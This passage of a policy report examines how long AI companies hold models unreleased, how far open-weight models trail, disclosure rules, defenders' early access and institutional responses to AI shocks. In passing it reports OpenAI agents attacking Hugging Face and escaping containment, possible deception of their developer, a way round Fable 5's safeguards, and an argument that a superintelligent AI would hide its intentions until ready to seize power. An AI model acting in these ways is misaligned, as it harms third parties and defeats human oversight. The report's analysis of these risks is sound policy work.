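Distillation also links the open lag to holding times. A developer who trains a model on a hosted model's answers has to wait until the hosted model is public, so an extra month of holding delays the imitation by a month. If open developers work independently, a longer holding time instead shortens the measured open lag, because their models keep improving while the best hosted model stays the same. A short lag may therefore mean that open developers are fast or that closed developers are holding back their best models. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that companies may have had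 better models than the ones they released.

### Documented holding times

Companies rarely say when they finished a model. The table lists the cases where at least one early date is public. The dates for o3 are from Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Earliest documented date | Public access | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 14 February 2019 (announced) | 5 November 2019 | 264 days |
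| LaMDA | May 2021 (announced) | 21 March 2023, in Bard | About 22 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3-mini | 20 December 2024 (announced) | 31 January 2025 | 42 days |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 (announced) | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 series | Late December 2024 (already in internal use) | 20 January 2025 | At least 3 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (internal use) | 9 June 2026, through the stronger Fable 5 | 105 days |

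The intervals start at different points. Some start when the model was announced, by which time it already existed, so the true holding time is longer. GPT-4's interval starts at the end of its main training and includes months in which OpenAI was still changing the model. In several cases, the released model also differed from the earlier one. Google put a small version of LaMDA into Bard, and the o3 that OpenAI released was not exactly the one whose scores it had announced.

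The list is also far from a random sample. Long delays attract attention, and companies that hold a model back for safety reasons often publish dates to explain the delay. A model that went on sale two weeks after its developer finished it would probably not be on the list. The list therefore makes the typical holding time look longer than it is.

Models that are never released have the opposite effect. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that attacked Hugging Face, and by early December it had not released GPT-6.1 Astra either. Such models have no release date, so any table of completed intervals leaves them out, even though the public has waited longest for them. Statisticians call this censoring. In a medical study, researchers can allow for patients who are still alive at the end because they know how many there are and when each joined. Outsiders don't know how many unreleased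 models exist, so they can't make the same correction.

An average of these seven cases would mean little because they are few and biased in both directions, and they can't show whether holding times are getting longer. They do show that companies have repeatedly kept important models unreleased for three months or more. Open models trail the best released models by about as long on general tests, so people who rely on downloadable models may be twice as far behind the best existing model as the usual figures suggest.

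The holding time for Mythos Preview was 105 days, up to the release of Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days later, on 4 November, by which time it had overtaken Fable 5 on the Progress Index. People who use only open models therefore waited at most 253 days, a little over eight months, for the kind of general ability Anthropic had in February. They may still be waiting for comparable hacking ability, since open models are further behind there.

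### Disclosure rules for internal models

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closest to requiring companies to reveal what unreleased models they have. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

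California officials may therefore learn of a dangerous internal model long before the public does. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, and a company must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to others. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a company would not have to disclose that its internal model had become far better at mathematics or legal work.

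SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, so this clause would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Another clause applies to models that deceive their developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, and it is less clear whether OpenAI's agents did that.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will use more than 10^25 operations in training. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model before training ends. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, from July 2025, also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused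 to sign it.

However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This supports Ord's view that oversight mostly begins with deployment. OpenAI could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission about a research model it never meant to sell.

The American government's voluntary review of new models could give officials earlier information. It covers the cybersecurity risks of certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Like the Californian summaries, it helps officials more than investors, schools or employers, who learn the results only if the government or the company publishes them.

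A public record of holding times would require much less information than these rules already do. For each model, the company would state when training ended, when its staff began using it and when the public could. Publishing these dates at release would reveal few trade secrets, but it would leave out every model that a company decides not to release. To include those, companies would have to report regularly how many finished models they were holding and how old each one was.

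## Whether open release below the frontier shrinks the overhang

Publishing a model weaker than the frontier may shorten the open lag, but it does not directly change the holding time. Whether the release shrinks the overhang therefore depends on how people and companies respond. A few round numbers, close to those for 2026, illustrate this.

### Gap, step and delay

Suppose the best model inside AI companies improves by 15 points a year on some index, or 1.25 points a month, and companies hold each model for three months. The gap between the best unreleased model and the best hosted one is then

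gap = speed × holding time = 1.25 × 3 = 3.75 points

This formula doesn't include the open lag. If open developers cut their lag from four months to zero, people who use only open models would be 3.75 points behind the best model in existence instead of 8.75. That would help them, but people outside the companies still couldn't use the remaining 3.75 points.

Open release could still affect the gap by changing the speed, the holding time, or both. Suppose competition from open models makes companies release after two and a half months, while the methods that open developers publish speed up progress to 18 points a year, or 1.5 points a month. The gap is again 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 points. Institutions would be worse off in one respect, since they would have to adapt to 18 points of change a year instead of 15.

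The argument from sudden discovery, though, is mainly about the size of the steps, not the size of the gap. If a company finishes a model every three months and releases each one after the same delay, the public sees steps of 3.75 points whether the delay is one month or twelve. But an interruption makes the steps larger. If companies release nothing for nine months and then return to their usual delay, the public gets a single step of 11.25 points. If disruption rises with the square of the step, that single step is three times as disruptive as three steps of 3.75 points combined.

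An open model that stays below the hosted frontier does not make this step smaller, because the best model available to the public is the same with or without it. An open model would have to overtake the hosted models to make a difference. If one were released 5 points above them during the nine months, the public would see a step of 5 points and then one of 6.25.

Real progress is less regular than this. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish a model's performance (such as its error rate in predicting text) from its capabilities (the problems it can solve). Performance improves continuously, but a capability such as adding three-digit numbers may appear after only a small increase in computing power. A small rise in an index can therefore have a large effect on a particular profession.

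### Finding abilities the developer missed

Open release might help people discover what existing models can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers can overlook dangerous capabilities. Anyone with the weights can look for these capabilities in ways that a hosted service does not allow.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, give several examples of what outsiders can do with a model's weights. Some research into how a model computes its answers requires them. Security testers can imitate an attacker more realistically with the weights than by sending requests to a service. Outsiders can also check whether a developer's claims match the model's behaviour. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models and has an interest in open release.

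Many people experiment with open models. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared over 38,000 adapted versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Most of these are probably small variations, but no single company could try so many. But people also discovered a lot about ChatGPT in its first day without access to its weights.

Lessons from a weaker model may also not apply to a stronger one. A training method often carries over, as R1's did to other models, but a particular ability may be missing from the weaker model. Jack Clark describes a test in which an AI agent has to use a simulator to work out the thermal properties of a material sample. The agent is not told whether the simulator is sound. The simulator may, for example, ignore a glued joint or heat that escapes through the sides.

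When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models succeeded only at their highest reasoning setting, and open models never succeeded. A laboratory that ran this test only on open models could have wrongly concluded that AI can't yet cope with a faulty simulator.

### Learning the trend

People who know how fast models improve are less likely to make this mistake. Somebody who follows open models and knows the holding time and the open lag can estimate how good the best unreleased model is. In the example above, they would add 8.75 points. This estimate works reasonably well for an average score but badly for abilities that appear abruptly. Making it also requires people to keep trying new models, which schools had little reason to do between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

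In 2026 Dean Ball, a former administration adviser quoted in the blogger Zvi's *AI #162*, thought that the most common view among the governments and civil society of middle powers was still that AI is "hitting a wall". He thought this view was especially widespread among elites in Western Europe and the Global South, and less so in the rich countries of East Asia. He also expected it to return in the United States as soon as some event could plausibly be interpreted as a wall.

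These are one observer's impressions, but if they are roughly right, many governments still did not understand how fast AI was improving after several years of easy access to hosted and open models. Western Europeans can use much the same models as Americans and East Asians, so differences in access do not explain the pattern Ball describes.

Weak open models could strengthen the belief that AI progress has hit a wall. A ministry that distrusts foreign services may test only models it can run itself. But the largest open models are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. The ministry would probably test a much smaller model, and might judge the whole field by one more than a year behind the best.

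### Competition and the speed of progress

Open models might also lead closed companies to release their own models sooner. R1 seems to have pushed OpenAI towards lower prices and more visible reasoning, but it is hard to identify a model that OpenAI released earlier because of it. The incentive is still plausible, since a company that loses customers to a free model has a reason to offer something better than its current product.

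This pressure is weaker if open models stay below the frontier, because customers who need the best model still have to pay for it. In August 2025, AI Frontiers described an "unspoken consensus" among AI companies to publish models behind the frontier and keep the most advanced ones closed. It objected that users would come to depend on a few firms. If companies publish only models that do not compete with their own best products, those models will do little to shorten holding times.

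Competition could also lead companies to hold models back longer, since a company with fast imitators has a reason to keep its best model for internal work. Commey points out that private incentives can lead companies to restrict or publish models when they shouldn't. Restricting a model protects subscription revenue, usage data and customers' dependence on the company, even if it does nothing for security. Publishing one can hurt a competitor or establish a standard while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

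Open release affects the speed of progress mainly through published methods. Pilz and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Everyone can use a published improvement, including the company in the lead. The leading companies publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Leading companies can therefore learn from open developers' papers while revealing little in return.

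A weaker model's weights are less useful to these companies, which already have better models. A developer worried about speeding up the race could therefore publish the weights and keep the training method secret. But outsiders would then learn less about how far the technique could go, since R1's method was among the most informative things DeepSeek published.

### What open weights add to cheap hosted models

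Most people who want to find out what AI can do are better off with a hosted model, which is stronger and often free. Open weights matter more to people who are turned away by a service or can't accept its terms. In July 2026, for example, hosted models refused to analyse real attack commands for Hugging Face's responders. A developer or government can also withdraw a hosted model, as happened to Fable 5 in June, but a downloaded model keeps working.

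Privacy is another reason, as AI Frontiers argues. Tse and colleagues add places without a reliable internet connection, and languages that commercial developers neglect.

Defenders might get some of these advantages without a public release. Commey suggests that hospitals, power companies and other important organisations could keep an approved model on their own machines without its developer publishing the weights. Alternatively, a hosted service could have an emergency mode that temporarily lifts restrictions for identified responders and records what they do. Both options require somebody to decide in advance who counts as a defender. It is easy enough to classify a power company but harder to classify a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software.

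The main disadvantage of open weights is that nobody can recall them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, explain that people can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, at little cost. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss the change. Licences offer limited protection, since Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes despite a clear prohibition. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open models in stages, as far as they can show is safe.

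Tse and colleagues agree that a developer can't monitor a model after publishing it or make users install a corrected version. They add that the largest models still require substantial computing power and expertise, so for now the danger comes mostly from well-resourced groups.

Keeping an open model below the frontier limits what it can do at release, but people searching it for useful abilities may later find one that the developer would not have published.

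### The case for keeping a closed lead

Some people think a gap between closed and open models is useful. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner popularised the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She doesn't think governments should try to block the spread of advanced AI indefinitely, even though she accepts that it could help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons.

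Her reason is that the cost of reproducing any given ability keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image recognition model to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A government can follow the very best models by watching the few companies with enormous computers, but to keep one dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, it has to watch more and more people. Toner writes that an ability that requires a world-class computing cluster often requires only a gaming chip a couple of years later.

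She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the real effort to limit nuclear weapons involved a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though the technology depends on a scarce material.

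Toner therefore wants society to use the time before an ability spreads. Developers can extend that time by delaying open equivalents, and researchers can extend it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Her suggestions include better security at power and water companies, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiles of protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly want to reduce the harm that follows from a given spread of a given capability, because controlling the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

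This view is compatible with publishing models below the frontier. Toner approved of keeping new frontier models private and releasing open equivalents months or years later. She values the delay, while supporters of open release mainly value what people learn once the models are released, so they would disagree about whether to shorten the delay from, say, six months to two.

Whether the time is long enough depends on the defence. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues that even America's lead of about seven months over China is critical, because it gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences. Seven months is plenty for a browser company to repair hundreds of flaws, but probably too short to develop a new vaccine. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check flaws found with AI and pass them on to defenders.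 Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

Toner has doubts of her own, because several threats might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Her argument also doesn't cover the danger that AI systems themselves might seize power.

### Why leaders stay ahead as abilities spread

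Pilz and colleagues explain why an ability can spread widely without the public getting any closer to the frontier. Better chips and algorithms make a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (what they call the access effect). They also let everyone get better performance for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore reach new abilities first and have moved further ahead by the time others reach the same abilities.

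Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every year. A company with a budget of $100 million reaches a new ability today. A company with $25 million has to wait two years, and by then the richer company's $100 million buys what would cost $400 million now. If both budgets stay the same, the smaller company is always two years behind. An open release lets the smaller company use the published model without waiting until it can afford to train an equally capable one, but the richer company is still ahead.

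One exception is handwritten digit recognition, where models have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, leaving almost no room for a lead. Big companies can also extend their lead by raising their spending faster than others or by keeping their methods secret.

A leading company can help defenders if it uses its better models to find flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues caution that this won't work everywhere. In biology, even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

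### A game about early access

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study how long a company should give defenders a new model before anyone else gets it. In the game, a defender and an attacker compete over software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users install the patch gradually, and all have it after nine weeks. The attacker has to either find the flaw and write an exploit or work backwards from a patch, and can then attack every week. A week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw reduces the defender's welfare by one unit.

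Both sides use AI, and each action has a weekly chance of success that depends on the model. If the chance is 0.31, the action takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. The table adds up these waits for a single flaw, excluding attacks that start from a patch.

| Model | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
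| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready three weeks before the patch ships. If only the defender has it and the attacker uses Opus 4.6, the patch ships a week and a half before the attacker is ready.

The full game shows the same pattern. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. If the attacker has to stay with Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26.

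The researchers also calculated the best temporary head start, assuming each week of delay costs the company something. With two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks. It improved welfare by 3.48 over immediate public release and reduced attack frequency to 0.27, so it achieved most of what permanent exclusion would. With one flaw, the best head start was about 12 weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 blocked hacking requests, so defenders kept their advantage beyond those nine weeks.

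The game does not include open models, but it suggests how they could reduce this protection. Suppose the best model that attackers can use without restrictions improves from Opus 4.5's level to Opus 4.6's. A defender with Mythos Preview would then ship the patch only a week and a half before the exploit is ready, instead of four weeks. The gap between open models and the frontier is an overhang for the public, but it also gives defenders with early access more time to patch.

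The result depends on attackers being unable to get a comparable model elsewhere. The game has only one AI company, and nobody steals its model or builds a rival. In reality, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 while Glasswing was running. The game also assumes that the defender can see the attacker's progress and that all users have a patch within nine weeks of its release. This describes Firefox better than volunteer projects.

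The probabilities are rough too. GPT-5.1 estimated them from test results while playing five kinds of security expert. When the researchers varied the estimates within the range of disagreement among the five roles, early access for defenders was still best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the models. But one model probably makes the same mistakes in all five roles. The attacker's advantage depends on these estimates as well as on the defender's extra steps, because with GPT-4o the defender would finish first.

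### When attackers can find substitutes

Commey drops the assumption that attackers have to wait and lets both sides find substitutes for a withheld model. Commey compares the welfare produced by four policies, first at a baseline and then under 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. The welfare units are arbitrary and can't be compared with those in the game above.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
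|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

At the baseline, the best policy is for the developer to publish the weights after 1.72 years. This is a form of open release below the frontier, because at 15 points a year the frontier would by then have advanced about 26 points. Commey does not recommend this particular delay, which is close to the calculation's two-year limit, and its advantage over publishing immediately with safeguards is small.

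A head start helps only if defenders finish their work in time. Let μ be the rate at which they put protection in place, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. The chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the head start ends is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, the defenders' speed μ is 2.5 and the attackers' speed λ is 0.95. At those values, the 24-week head start from the game would succeed 58% of the time, and a nine-week head start 33% of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers fast (λ = 4), even a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it hardly helps.

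The case for releasing to everyone also depends on whether attackers or defenders have more trouble finding substitutes. If defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at only 0.2, an open release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected ability after one year as to the defenders'. Programmes that verify security professionals reduce what defenders gain from open weights, because they make it easier for real defenders to use the best hosted models.

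The ranking depends at least as much on the benefits Commey assigns to openness, such as privacy, competition and local control. At the baseline, the annual benefit is 0.34 for open weights with safeguards and 0.08 for controlled access. Controlled access is best in 31.5% of combinations in the quarter with the smallest premium for openness, but in only 6.5% in the quarter with the largest. The model therefore can't show that open release helps society, because Commey assumes much of that benefit.

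The shares in the table change with the range of assumptions and are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations if the range is narrow and in 32.3% if it is wide. Safeguards can be worth including even though experts can remove them, and this lesson is more robust. Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective. Developers could measure both effects before a release.

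### Which gaps open release can narrow

Open release can do the most to narrow the elicitation gap, which exists because nobody yet knows everything a model can do. Researchers can study the published model closely, and some of the methods they discover will work on stronger models. Studying the published model will not reveal abilities that only the stronger models have.

Open release below the frontier does not directly narrow the gap between what insiders can use and what everyone else can. That gap depends on how long companies hold models before releasing them and how fast the models improve, and there is little evidence that weaker open models shorten the wait. A company that wants to close the gap has to release its best models sooner or tell people more about them.

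Open release has an unpredictable effect on whether people notice advances that are already public. Most institutions don't keep up with new models, so they usually miss another open one. Occasionally one attracts wide attention, as R1 did, and people become aware of those advances within days. Gradual release is meant to prevent this kind of sudden discovery.

Open release is more promising as a way to narrow the adoption gap, at least for organisations that can't send their data to an outside company, need a model for a neglected language or find hosted services too expensive. According to Commey, Meta claimed that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines for about half the price of GPT-4o. But a firm that has paid for ChatGPT and barely uses it already has a model. It needs time to work out how to use it, and will have less time if open methods make the next model arrive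 sooner.

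## Whether the shocks overwhelmed institutions or moved them to act

An overhang matters more if sudden discoveries do lasting damage than if institutions recover within weeks. Between 2022 and 2026, most institutions coped with the discoveries that people cite as shocks. A few made decisions they soon withdrew, and one group, the volunteers who maintain open-source software, had more work than it could do.

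The table gives the first response from outside the companies concerned, counted from the day the discovery or product became public.

| Case | What outsiders did not know | How it came out | First response | Did the response last? | Did an essential function fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | That GPT-4 was already trained; little about ChatGPT itself | Free website | 5 days: Stack Overflow's ban | The ban did; New York's school block lasted about four and a half months | Stack Overflow's reviewers could not keep up |
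| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | American companies' methods and training costs | Open weights and a free app | 4 days: the US Navy's ban | Nvidia's loss lasted three weeks to five months; South Korea's app suspension, ten weeks | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Its hacking ability, for six weeks | Leak, then announcement | Same day as the announcement: meeting with bank chiefs | Repairs continued for months | Open-source maintainers fell behind |
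| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | A way round its safeguards | Report by Amazon researchers | 3 days after release: export controls | 18 days | No |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | What OpenAI's agents were doing | The victim's announcement, then OpenAI's | 11 days: an industry alliance | Inquiries continued into the autumn | OpenAI's containment, before the public knew |
| Encryption scare, 2026 | A theoretical result about lattices | Rumours, then papers | 4 days: request for a briefing in Congress | Too early to say | No |

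### Who fell behind

An overwhelmed institution stops performing a function, quickly reverses a measure it has taken, or builds up a lasting backlog. No stock market came close to any of these. People could still trade Nvidia's shares after their record fall, and if investors were wrong about chips, the losses fell mostly on those who sold too cheaply. Chegg's losses did last, probably because many of its customers had found something they preferred, which they would have found eventually even if it had arrived more gradually.

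New York's schools meet the test better, since they hastily blocked ChatGPT and then reversed the decision within one school year. But teaching continued throughout, so the failure was fairly mild, and this is only one school system.

Regulators in Italy and South Korea also withdrew measures within weeks, but they got changes in return. The US Commerce Department's controls on Fable 5 are harder to classify. The government also got promises in return, but if Anthropic's tests are right, it had misjudged how unusual the model was. This is probably the closest any regulator came to being overwhelmed.

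Security teams with paid staff, such as Mozilla's, mostly kept up, but volunteers fell behind. At the repair rate in Garrity's count, maintainers would need more than four years to fix the remaining flaws reported to them, or almost two years at the higher rate on Anthropic's dashboard. Both estimates are crude, because the repair rate could change and many of the flaws are minor.

Stack Overflow's reviewers, who were also volunteers, similarly faced a great deal of plausible machine output in December 2022. The site banned it too quickly for anyone to know whether a lasting backlog would have formed.

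Surprise was not the main difficulty in either case. Knowing about Mythos Preview a year earlier would not have shortened the maintainers' queue unless somebody had used the year to pay for help. Spreading the reports over a longer period would have helped, though, and some maintainers asked for that. This is the best evidence in any of the cases that one large step in capability can do more harm than several small ones.

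OpenAI's failure to contain its agents was the most serious in the table. It led to the public discovery, so it is not evidence that discoveries overwhelm institutions.

### Releases that caused no comparable alarm

These cases are well known because something happened. Finding out what causes a shock also requires looking at the many releases after which little happened. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. If a record score were enough to cause a shock, there would have been one about every two months. Epoch AI also found that every leading model since 2023 was American, so R1 never held the record.

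OpenAI's first reasoning models produced two of the largest increases in the record. In September 2024 they raised it by roughly six points, and in December the full version of o1 raised it another six, to 142.7, according to Epoch AI. The next two reasoning models to set a record, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, added only about two points each. Yet neither of OpenAI's releases seems to have led to bans, emergency meetings or a fall in share prices. Nvidia's shares reached a record high less than three weeks after the December release.

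R1 scored about three points less than o1, and later open models equalled or surpassed it. These are Epoch AI's scores from a slightly different edition of the index:

| Open model | Release | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | China | 139.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | China | 141.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | China | 145.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | August 2025 | United States | 139.6 |
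| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | China | 145.1 |

None of the later four caused a reaction close to that of January 2025. The updated R1 is the most useful comparison because it came from the same company under the same name, with open weights and a better score. Nvidia's shares rose clearly above their pre-R1 price the following month. However, quiet releases leave few traces, and a systematic search of news archives and share prices might find smaller reactions.

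The release of Kimi K3, a stronger open model than any of these, did lower share prices in July 2026, though Nvidia's fell much less than after R1. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, wrote that the debate about open models had become urgent because of the attack on Hugging Face and a big step towards closing the capability gap, presumably Kimi K3. When the better Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November, one concern in the press was that Chinese models might be falling behind.

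### What the shocks had in common

Ease of use explains the shock over ChatGPT well and the shock over R1 fairly well, since both were free, whereas o1 was not. It doesn't explain the shocks over Mythos Preview, which hardly anyone could use, or over whatever had supposedly broken RSA, which nobody outside Anthropic could use. Price matters to investors, but they ignored DeepSeek's low training cost for a month after the V3 report.

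The developer's nationality explains most of the bans on DeepSeek, but it does not explain why later and better Chinese models had less effect, and it is irrelevant to the other cases. Secrecy alone does not explain the shocks either, since OpenAI held back both GPT-4 and o3 for months without causing much alarm. Timing probably made the R1 sell-off worse, because American companies had just announced enormous spending plans, but a similar coincidence can be found in almost any week.

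A discovery seems more likely to cause a shock when outsiders can grasp it in one sentence and see an obvious consequence for particular people. For example, pupils can hand in essays they did not write, AI companies may need fewer of Nvidia's chips, or criminals may soon be able to break into banks. A six-point gain on an index has no such obvious consequence. A shock also seems more likely when people see that everybody else has noticed the discovery, as they did with DeepSeek's app.

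This explanation was easy to construct after seeing the cases, and with six shocks and at least five possible causes, several others would fit about as well. Alarms that involved no newly discovered ability, such as the Citrini report, do give this explanation some support. In the same month, February 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published a widely read essay comparing the moment to the early days of Covid, and the leader of a safety team at Anthropic resigned with a warning that the world was in peril. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* describes how this unsettled mainly people who were already worried.

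People who follow the technology closely may also be harder to shock. In *Mythos is Just the New Normal*, Miessler (2026) was surprised by the reaction to Mythos Preview but not by the model, and expected similar jumps at least once or twice a year. He is only one commentator, though, and other specialists may not share his attitude.

### How crises lead to new policy

A shock can be useful if it makes governments do something they should have done earlier. Political scientists have studied this effect in other kinds of disaster for decades. In 1984, John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem. In his account, policy changes when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood come together. He called this opportunity a window, and it closes quickly.

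In *After Disaster*, Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote his narrower definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, concentrates that harm in a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition quite well, but Mythos Preview fits less well because Anthropic had talked to officials before the announcement.

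Some focusing events have large effects on policy, as when the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. American school shootings get much attention but seldom change policy, because each side uses them to promote its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event tends not to create an opportunity for policy change, since experience usually has to accumulate first. Passing a law also does not prove that anyone has learned from that experience.

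In the conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) revised his earlier suggestion that disasters teach policymakers what the real problem is, which he had come to consider at best incomplete. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, which included many provisions the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not start until more than a year later. Birkland also disputes the belief that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 killed the American nuclear industry, which was already in decline by 1974. In his view, an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it cannot create a policy without an existing proposal.

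Governments seem to have responded to AI largely by reusing or extending existing policies. After ChatGPT, the EU expanded a clause it already had, and governments treated DeepSeek much as they had treated TikTok. The NSA's December 2026 advice on encryption also followed an existing policy.

Officials also use the powers they already have. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and much else, but Congress mainly passed harsher penalties and more money for school security because it could legislate on those. Italy's regulator treated ChatGPT as a personal data issue because it is a data protection authority. The Commerce Department had export controls, so it responded to its concern about hacking with a rule about nationality. Preparing suitable legal powers in advance might therefore improve the response to a shock more than an early look at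 the model would.

This research poses a problem for supporters of gradual release. If governments respond more readily to sudden events than to slowly changing figures, a series of small steps may give them less reason to prepare, even though it gives them more time. DeLeo and colleagues studied Covid because it was a slow, long crisis rather than a classic focusing event. It dominated the attention of Congress and the press, but by early 2021 policymakers had not yet learned much from it that they could apply to similar dangers. However, the same researchers note that figures can have the effect of a sudden event when they worsen fast enough, and AI capabilities are improving quickly.

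Birkland looked for an event's effects in the two years that followed. The EU agreed on the AI Act about a year after ChatGPT's release. By Birkland's two-year standard, it is too early to judge what the events of 2026 will lead to.

### Waiting for a small disaster

Scott Alexander, who blogs about AI risk, took a similar view of politics in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He argued that the public hates making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but will accept almost anything after the first small one, which he calls a foreshock. His examples are the attacks of 2001, Covid and the attack on Hugging Face. He therefore advised people who worry about AI to use their limited political influence on preventive measures only where waiting for a foreshock would be too late.

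Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, but he doesn't think criminal use of open models is one. If criminals used them for hacking, they might do billions of dollars in damage, companies would face lawsuits, and governments would ban open models long before the internet collapsed. For bioterrorism, he notes that the median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would cause a panic first.

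The best objection is one he raises himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is only slightly helpful. Suppose attempts occur at random at an average rate of *a* per year, and that AI takes *T* years to go from doubling the danger to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance that no attempt comes in between, and hence no warning, is

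*e*^(−*aT*)

If attempts happen once every two years on average, the chance of no attempt during a two-year interval is 37%. If the interval is only six months, the chance rises to 78%. These numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the argument depends on the speed of progress. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. Doubling the rate of attempts lowers these chances to 14% and 61%, so his reply helps much less if progress is fast. He also thinks that hacking alone will get governments' attention.

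The formula somewhat favors his argument, because a small attack is a useful warning only if investigators discover that AI helped. A ban after such an attack would also come too late for open models that people had already downloaded.

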